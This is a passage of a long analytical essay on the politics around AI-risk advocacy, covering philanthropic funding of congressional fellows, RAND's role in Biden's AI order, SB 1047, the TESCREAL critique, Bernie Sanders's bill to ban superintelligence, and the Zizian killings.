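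Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon reported that it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which nobody has seriously disputed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and another Moskovitz foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The ties to AI companies were also real. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 and had once run MIRI. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, a friendlier profile of Horizon,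 notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI too.

The implied charge was regulatory capture, in which the fellows turn Congress's attention from the harms AI already does to the risk of extinction, and the remedy for that risk is a licensing system that only rich companies can satisfy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Politico that the network's message to lawmakers was "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert staff into Congress who might write the rules on AI.

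In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) relayed the report to Fortune's readers as the story of an organization "covertly wielding influence". The word "covertly" is hard to justify, because Horizon announced its fellows publicly and listed them on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. It would be fairer to say that the arrangement was public but hardly anyone outside the field knew about it. A constituent who called a senator's office would not have learned who paid the person working on AI.

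Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, answered the charge about licensing by saying that rules aimed at the most powerful models would put costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller competitors who were exempt. Politico followed this with the objection that limits on who may do risky work would favor today's leaders. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends mainly on where the rule sets its threshold and how fast a growing company reaches it. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their hosts. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

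Effective altruists discussing the October report online were annoyed that it made their worries about AI look frivolous, even though they had written about those worries at great length. Some also complained about critics who leave out the movement's work on global health. One participant disagreed, arguing that Open Philanthropy did influence Congress and that the community should learn to explain itself to outsiders instead of blaming journalists.

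In mid-December Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, an old and prominent think tank, had played a key part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and to report very large computing clusters. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told staff in October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". A RAND spokesperson said the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that it had provided "substantial" written drafts.

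The money behind RAND's AI work is well documented. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, part of which went to a center for research on China and to RAND's graduate school. In explaining a further $2.5 million, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with his earlier work in intelligence research, at Georgetown University and in the White House. The larger gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though RAND had also received support in April. RAND had hidden little of what went into the order. A senior RAND official had set out six recommendations in public testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, and by one hostile count the order adopted all six.

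The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records the newspaper later obtained to describe how Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the center, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep. But according to the same records, the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers rather than Moskovitz paid him. Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner notes that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which fits this case well, since the chip controls predate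 Anthropic's letter by more than two years.

Shared belief is still a form of influence. A donor who funds only people already worried about advanced AI can lead officials to hear more about that worry and less about others, without instructing anyone. Moskovitz seems to have taken the separate issue of a conflict of interest seriously. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

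### Other donors' fellows

Others had used Horizon's method before. In 2022 Politico reported that the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) objected that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. In December 2023 Bordelon himself reported on the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society that has long placed scientists in Congress. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Politico found that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting the society while its fellows worked on AI rules. Conservatives also have programs, such as the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains congressional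 and administration staff.

Microsoft and Google had a more direct commercial interest in the rules than Moskovitz did, while effective altruists had a more definite idea of what the rules should achieve. It is hard to say which should trouble voters more. The companies also have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, compared with $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together.

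Congress accepts outside staff because it has few experts of its own. Until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years, but Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it to make government smaller. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that private fellowships do some good, but asked why Congress relies on the private sector "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to attract donors, says that every fellow who had finished Horizon's program stayed in policy or public service. The Washington Examiner cited this tendency to stay as a reason for concern.

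### From Politico to Congress

Partisan outlets changed the story as they repeated it. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, said Bordelon's October report was about a "left-wing" billionaire-backed organization. The label had some basis, since Moskovitz is a large Democratic donor, but Horizon has since placed more fellows with congressional Republicans (nine offices) than with Democrats (six). One fellow worked for Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who wrote a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer.

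The link between the House Science Committee's letter of December 14, 2023, and Politico's reporting is weaker than it looks, though the two are often mentioned together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the government, was creating an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists six signers, three from each party, led by the Republican chairman Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes a request for details of how the institute would choose and oversee the organizations it paid. Politico presented the letter as a challenge to an expected partnership with RAND. The letter cannot have been a response to Bordelon's article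 on RAND and the executive order, which came out a day later. His October report may well have influenced the signers or their staff, but a science committee might also ask about open competition for grants in any new program.

The link to press coverage is clearer in Ted Cruz's case. In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about staff whom outside groups paid under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that critics had "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their funders' benefit, and cited Bordelon's October report in a footnote. In another footnote, he cited a March 2024 New York Post article about effective altruists "secretly" placing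 followers at the heart of Biden's White House.

Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. The Senate Commerce Committee announced the inquiry under the title *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) similarly referred to "tech money". Over nine months, the portrayal of the funder had changed from a charity with a philosophy and an investment in one AI company to Big Tech.

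In a September letter to Matheny, also released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz relied on Politico for his account of RAND's drafting and added several mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, which it never was. He wrote that Matheny was one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had stepped down the previous December. He cited Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, as evidence of RAND's closeness to OpenAI, but she had lost her seat on OpenAI's board after voting to dismiss its chief executive. Most of the letter is about censorship. Cruz argued that AI safety was a new pretext for it, referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and asked for all of RAND's federal contracts on misinformation.

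The effect on policy is hard to isolate. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism, to the new institute. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway. That July the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. He would almost certainly have revoked it even if Bordelon had never written about Horizon. But the reporting gave Republicans names, sums of money and a picture of an organized network, all of which were still useful when David Sacks began to speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

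### California's SB 1047

The same portrayal appeared in California in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and keep a way to shut the models down. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy and FTX, so opponents could point to a real connection with effective altruism.

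Some opponents of the bill made effective altruist influence their main argument. Brian Chau, who debated Holly Elmore at Manifest that June, led a group called Alliance for the Future. In its appeal against the bill, the group warned that legislators were acting under the influence of effective altruist activists, who would go on to staff the new regulator. The appeal doesn't show that the group took this argument from Politico, because accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, had been attacking effective altruists online for a year or more before Bordelon's first report. In July the newsletter Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had cofounded a company selling AI safety tools that might profit from the bill. Hendrycks gave up his stake. This criticism was better than Chau's because it identified a specific person who stood to gain from a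 specific law, and the conflict of interest could be fixed.

The bill's most influential opponents hardly relied on its links to effective altruism. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities and developers who share their models openly. Lofgren, who had led the letter to NIST, objected that it was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Her objection resembles what Politico's critics had said, and she may have read them, but it concerned the bill's priorities rather than its supporters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones proved just as dangerous.

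The response to SB 1047 was also evidence against the theory of capture. If safety rules were meant to protect the leading companies, those companies should have wanted this bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's position partly fits the suspicion about Moskovitz's investment, but a company founded by people worried about AI safety might have taken it anyway.

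### Should reporters disclose the ties?

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues for disclosure. Its writer, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, also wrote the Techdirt attack on the "AI doomers". She wants journalists to ask who is giving the warning, what framework shaped it, and who pays for the work whenever a story raises fears of uncontrolled AI. She complains that reports seldom mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn or Bankman-Fried, and that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, could pass for a small nonprofit after receiving more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She is right to object, because a reader who sees five alarmed organizations quoted in one article would want to know if the same donor pays for four of them.

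The essay is weaker as an argument about AI. Weiss-Blatt says that scenarios of AI killing everyone are "riddled with holes" but does not examine any, because "the validity of the claims hardly matters". Validity matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to support a law, and knowing who paid for a study does not establish whether its claims are valid. Weiss-Blatt says she is not asking reporters to denounce every claim by a rationalist, only to explain its place in the network. But a reporter who does this without testing the claims leaves the audience to assume the worst.

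Her own evidence also suggests that donors were not the main reason for the alarming headlines of 2023. A Guardian journalist said the paper's article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on best cases. A Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared, and a New York Times conversation with Microsoft's unsettling chatbot became one of that paper's most-read stories ever. Editors had a commercial motive to print frightening stories about AI whether or not Moskovitz funded fellowships.

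Weiss-Blatt wants the three questions asked when a story evokes fear, but exempts optimists because they "build" while the doomers try to stop them. But optimists such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang also have money at stake. Journalists have ties too. Readers of Transformer's article on congressional fellowships might like to know that its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from Open Philanthropy. The article's figures for Meta's and Google's lobbying come from public disclosures, so anyone can check them.

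## The left: the TESCREAL critique and Sanders's ban

Nirit Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to say who funds warnings about AI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres asked why anyone was trying to build such powerful machines, and they trace much of the motivation to eugenics. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded DAIR, a research institute independent of the big technology companies. Torres is a philosopher who spent about a decade among the longtermists and now considers them dangerous. Many writers on the left have learned from "The TESCREAL Bundle", their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, to treat predictions of AI doom and AI utopia as one project.

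### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

Gebru and Torres first object on engineering grounds that several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without agreeing on what it is. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes in *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Engineers can test a speech recognizer because they know what it should do. They cannot write such a test for a machine that should do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, puts this problem of "undefined" applications first. Many AI-risk advocates would agree with this part of the critique.

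In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 Truthdig article for general readers, Torres accepts that companies want AGI partly for profit but thinks the rest of the motive comes from seven ideologies. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn people into something better than human, possibly immortal. The Extropians, the futurists whom Yudkowsky discovered as a teenager, were the first organized transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow, and cosmists expect people to merge with machines and spread through the universe. The other three ideologies are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

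Gebru and Torres call these ideologies a bundle because the same people are involved in several of them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is a transhumanist who wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, worked with Yudkowsky and helped to found longtermism. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that repeating such lists throughout the paper had become unmanageable, and "hence the acronym was born". Gebru added that she had mainly been interested in "the eugenics angle".

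That angle starts with Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres place transhumanists in a later wave of eugenics that would change people directly, through genetic engineering and similar technology. Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because its followers want to go beyond the human species rather than just perfect it. The older attitudes have also persisted. Bostrom once listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He also sent the Extropians a racist email about intelligence. When Torres found it decades later, Bostrom apologized for the slur in it but, Torres complains, did not take back the claim.

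The history in the TESCREAL critique is mostly sound, and it gives people a fair reason to ask what transhumanists now believe about race and disability, but it is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to serve eugenics, and statisticians who despise eugenics still use both.

According to Torres, transhumanists expected AGI to bring them paradise, until some of them noticed that it might kill everyone instead. Those who worry about this still want the paradise, while accelerationists think it is safe to hurry. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, includes Torres's view that the futures imagined by accelerationists and effective altruists are "more or less identical". Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop pursuing AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to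 test.

### Objections and replies

The obvious complaint about the TESCREAL critique is that it relies on guilt by association. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Against TESCREALISM* that by this logic a donation from Peter Thiel would make everyone at the Red Cross bad. Torres invited the complaint in a 2023 article by defining a "TESCREAList" as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", which would include a donor to malaria charities who also reads LessWrong. In a later reply to critics, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres sets a stricter test that requires a TESCREAList to believe that humanity ought to create a posthuman species. This excludes the malaria donor and probably many of the scientists who have warned about extinction, since people can fear being replaced by machines without holding that belief.

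In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the critique. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything about AI, but both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to share a surprising number of beliefs about voting and free speech. Pointing out these shared assumptions helps outsiders, but Brennan thinks Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everybody in it. An effective altruist may well be convinced that AI is dangerous and have no interest in transhumanism.

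Torres replies that neither author ever claimed that all TESCREALists are the same, and attributes the quarrels among them to "the narcissism of small differences". Torres asks skeptics to imagine a map of ideologies six feet wide. The seven look distinct up close but merge into one spot from across the room, and Gebru and Torres are more than five feet from that spot on the map. Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader on LessWrong, where the reply also appeared, guessed that the figure was below 20% even among technology company employees, but neither had a survey to support the estimate.

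The reply is weakest where it compares people who want to stop AI with people who want to speed it up. Torres likens Yudkowsky to Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. Both men hope that posthumans will one day fill the galaxy, and Torres says that neither would much mind if biological humans disappeared along the way. The only significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky wants to be sure the AI shares human values before anyone builds it. That difference is nearly all that matters to a legislator, because Verdon would build superintelligence as soon as possible and Yudkowsky would have governments prevent it. As Brennan notes, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres's position on policy is therefore close to Yudkowsky's.

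Some critics of the acronym are on the left themselves. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote an essay that classed it with conspiracy theories, and later criticized it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They want a left-wing futurism and object that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies. Torres concedes that it is not "entirely inaccurate" to call the acronym a term of abuse, since they and Gebru coined it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous.

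### The "cult of AI"

Journalists took up the acronym before the First Monday paper came out. By mid-2023 Torres could point to uses of it in the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat. David Z. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, a 2024 newsletter, used it to help explain the fraud at FTX and sneered at "the ever-embarrassing Eliezer Yudkowsky". In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), published in the British socialist magazine Tribune, the writer takes Torres as "my guide to this question" of what technology billionaires really believe. ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally* relays Torres's charge that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. This is a kind of extinction warning, but one in which capitalists and their wishes are to blame, whereas Yudkowsky fears that AI will kill people whatever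 its makers want.

In September 2026 Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit site read by many people who work on technology regulation, published an essay by Nathalie Maréchal (2026), *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*. She writes of "billionaire believers", says the big technology companies are "in thrall" to the cult, and warns that "the kooks are now in power". She says the believers expect AGI to be sentient and all-knowing, people to upload their minds and merge with it, and the resulting posthumans to succeed *Homo sapiens*. She cites the TESCREAL paper but is happy to use other words, since some of her colleagues find the acronym off-putting. She calls the wider worldview "technofascism" and divides it into the AI cult and the Dark Enlightenment, another name for neoreaction.

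Elon Musk is her main example. She starts with the stock market listing of his company SpaceX, which briefly made him a trillionaire and which he promoted to investors partly on the promise of superhuman AI. She then turns to hate speech, his attempts to buy elections and his destruction of American aid programs, and is appalled that the World Economic Forum still invited him to speak. There he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. Most of this is an argument about Musk's power and character, which doesn't show whether his prediction is likely to come true.

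Musk was also one of the first celebrities to raise the alarm about AI. Torres's 2023 article quotes his remark that AI developers are "summoning the demon", and the Associated Press named him in September 2026 among the technology leaders at odds with Donald Trump over government oversight. Maréchal introduces him as a salesman and a zealot. In her account of the creed, believers look forward to the end of humanity, and the danger is that they have the money to bring it about. She lists the idea that AI is "promising/threatening" enormous changes among the conclusions that mainstream discussion has borrowed from the cult. A policymaker who accepted this might well regulate AI companies more strictly, but would probably discount a scientist's warning about losing control of AI as an idea picked up from the cult.

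By calling the belief a cult, Maréchal also has to describe it in its strangest form. Neither OpenAI's definition of AGI nor the fear that AI might escape human control requires a machine to be sentient or omnipotent. A system that was just very good at planning and hacking could be dangerous enough. Torres had called TESCREALism "a 'religion' for atheists" in 2023, and Cade Metz made the comparison to religion in the New York Times two years later. But Metz was describing a few hundred people around a building in Berkeley, while Maréchal's cult includes the heads of some of the world's largest companies, few of whom act like members of the same religious group.

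### Marketing, distraction and autocomplete

Other critics on the left doubt that the executives believe any of it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in *The AGI Mythology* that companies such as OpenAI seized on the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". Warnings of doom can also serve as marketing, since a company that calls its product a threat to civilization is also telling investors how powerful it is. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call all of artificial intelligence "a con" in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

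The marketing theory is partly plausible for chief executives, who profit from attention and rarely stop building. It does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk about the danger. It is also hard to reconcile with the TESCREAL critique, which treats those warning about AI as sincere believers in a coming godlike machine. Maréchal tries to hold both views, calling the companies' claims typical hype that is nevertheless "grounded in a particular set of beliefs". That is possible, since many people exaggerate things they sincerely believe, but then we can infer little from the exaggeration about whether the danger is real.

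The distraction charge is that discussing rogue superintelligence takes a committee's time away from biased software, surveillance and the people whose work trained the models. Companies may also prefer rules about a machine that does not exist yet to rules about their current products. In *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Quinn (2026) recommends a book on AI and eugenics as a "reality check" on both hype and doomerism. The charge is plausible for committees because their time is limited, but researchers who tested ordinary readers found little sign that news of extinction risk made them care less about present harms.

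Some people on the left think their own side is wrong to dismiss AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay from early 2026, quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated their role in this discussion". The essay cites writers in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 who claim that chatbots only predict or rearrange words. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Much of this goes back to Bender, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" with Gebru and two others in 2021, and who holds that a system trained only on text cannot *in principle* learn meaning. No improvement in AI could refute that claim, but magazines repeat it as if it were a finding about what AI can do. In the fall of 2025, N+1 predicted that progress would stall, but three much stronger models came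 out a few weeks later.

The essay is especially good on a contradiction in Doctorow's claim that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with AI that cannot do the job. If the AI is useless, the left needs only to wait for the bubble to burst, but if it can do the job, unions and governments have a great deal to prepare for. The essay compares the dismissive attitude to AI with conservatives' treatment of climate change.

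Readers objected in the comments. One complained that the essay quotes accurate criticisms and then calls them "plugging their ears". Another, a historian, said that humanities scholars were worried mostly about what AI was doing to their students, and much less about whether it understands anything. A few magazine quotations cannot establish what "the left" thinks, and the essay says that left-of-center politicians take AI more seriously than the intellectuals do. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was running for Congress on AI regulation, attributed this to contact with worried constituents.

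Transformer hardly mentions the rationalists when it explains the left's indifference. It blames academic linguistics, the departure of optimistic researchers for industry, the memory of cryptocurrency, and executives who build technology that they say might destroy the world. If that is right, left-wing magazines would probably have dismissed superintelligence even if trade unionists had been the first to worry about it. Gebru links this explanation to the critique of rationalists, because she coauthored both the parrots paper and the TESCREAL paper. Readers who already thought AI was autocomplete could also find in her work an account of why others disagreed.

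### Sanders's path to a ban

The exception the essay names is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and the best-known socialist in American politics. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centers for AI. In February 2026 he told the Senate that AI and robotics were part of the most profound technological revolution in history (Sanders 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record). Gairola (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*, reported that he warned in the same speech of nearly 100 million lost jobs, deeper inequality and existential risk.

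A month later Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the moratorium into a bill. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The draft text, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens its findings with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. People who live near data centers object to them for much more ordinary reasons, so Sanders was attaching the rationalists' worry to a cause that already had local support. In June he proposed a public wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

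On September 3 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. They unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

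The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI-risk advocates usually use the word for systems that far surpass people, and would call one that only matches them AGI. The bill also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". A regulator would have to decide when a system had reached either threshold, which is close to the testing problem that Gebru and Torres raised. The bill's likely effect is also close to the remedy they propose, since companies forbidden to build general systems could still build narrow ones.

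### Contacts and coverage

The public record of Sanders's dealings with AI-risk advocates is fairly thin. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Sanders had held a briefing for colleagues with unnamed experts the week before he unveiled the bill. That week he also attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The conference was presumably the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where a photograph in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows him speaking on September 15.

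Cappelletti also reported that employees of the AI companies openly endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support for the bill is hard to explain as marketing, since both men were asking Congress to ban what their employers were trying to build.

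Left-wing coverage described the danger of superintelligence and blamed Big Tech for it. The headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) continues with a warning that superintelligence "Could Kill Countless Numbers of People", and the summary beneath it reads "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". An earlier Common Dreams report connected the bill to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The technology press emphasized the penalties. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* compared them with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and Stan's (2026) headline was *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

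On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) opened neutrally and quoted Sanders's phrase about "AI oligarchs", but it said he had introduced the bill when he had only announced it. Users of the conservative forum Free Republic reposted Politico's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) and tagged it "bancommunism", "domesticterrorists" and "ludditedemagogues". The libertarian magazine Reason said in a November headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI, a fair worry given the words "match or exceed".

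None of these headlines or tags mentions rationalists or effective altruists. The Free Republic users already hated Sanders and didn't need Yudkowsky as a reason to dislike the bill, so people may judge it by Sanders's reputation instead. That could hurt the bill with Republicans just as much as a link to rationalists would. It probably helps with the left, because few people suspect Sanders of working for Big Tech.

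### What Sanders took and what was left out

Sanders adopted the central claim, that people may build a machine smarter than themselves and be unable to control it. Like Yudkowsky, he wants governments to stop this everywhere, and he answers the objection about China by noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders and Casar go further than Yudkowsky in that they would ban superintelligence for good, while Yudkowsky, by Torres's account, still wants it once researchers know how to make it share human values.

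Sanders and Casar base their public case on oligarchs, jobs and a string of recent AI-powered cyberattacks, not on trillions of future people, uploaded minds or anyone's p(doom). Casar has urged Democrats to become "AI populists" and complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Nothing about the bill is TESCREAL by Torres's stricter test, which requires a wish for posthumans, even though the bill's main idea was for years associated with people whom Torres puts at the center of the bundle.

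Sanders also relies on the companies' own alarm. He says their leaders "publicly acknowledge" that they do not fully understand the technology, and he treats this as a confession. If the marketing theory is right and the leaders are only advertising, the confession is weak evidence. The incidents are stronger evidence, because companies gain nothing obvious from admitting that their systems got out of control.

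The bill has almost no chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and other Democrats have proposed milder measures. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The S in TESCREAL refers to the idea that AI might improve itself faster and faster.

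## The Zizians and the attacks on Sam Altman's home

Since early 2025, reporters have written about a small group with rationalist origins that police connect with several killings. Police mean it literally when they call the group a cult, whereas Nathalie Maréchal used "cult of AI" as a figure of speech. Outsiders named the group's members Zizians after Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz and had moved to the Bay Area hoping to work on AI risk.

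LaSota attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality and then turned against it. In November 2019 she and three others, in robes and masks, blocked the way into a country retreat where the Center was holding a reunion, and deputies arrested them. She taught that eating meat was monstrous and that the two halves of a brain could be separate people with different genders. She regarded the AI safety organizations as corrupt, and wanted any superintelligence to protect animals as well as humans. Her associates were mostly young and good at mathematics or computing, and several were transgender. LaSota and Michelle Zajko, another alleged member, both reject the words "Zizian" and "cult". In a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko wrote that the press had made them sound like "the Manson family".

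### Six deaths and the charges

In November 2022, some of the group were living in box trucks on rented land in Vallejo, California, and faced eviction. Prosecutors say that Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham and Emma Borhanian attacked the landlord, Curtis Lind. According to Courthouse News, the attack shattered the right side of Lind's skull and left a samurai sword through his torso. Lind shot and killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham. On New Year's Eve, someone shot Zajko's parents, Richard and Rita, in their Pennsylvania home. Lind recovered and was due to testify about the attack, but someone killed him on January 17, 2025. Three days later, a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont killed Border Patrol Agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a passenger in the car.

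VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to Border Patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) calls these six deaths a string of homicides linked to the group. The total is correct, but two of the dead were Zizians. Lind shot Borhanian, and a Border Patrol agent shot Bauckholt. The press has reported no convictions for the other four killings.

Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car in Vermont, could face the death penalty. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports that Youngblut pleaded not guilty to four charges, which cover murdering Maland, assaulting two other agents and brandishing a pistol. A federal firearms investigator says Youngblut drew the pistol and fired at Maland without warning. The defense says officers had followed the pair for days, and that agents kept them at the roadside for about 36 minutes and forced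 them out of the car before anyone fired. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that a hearing in September 2026 was the first in more than a year, and that the judge was unhappy with how slowly the government was sharing its evidence.

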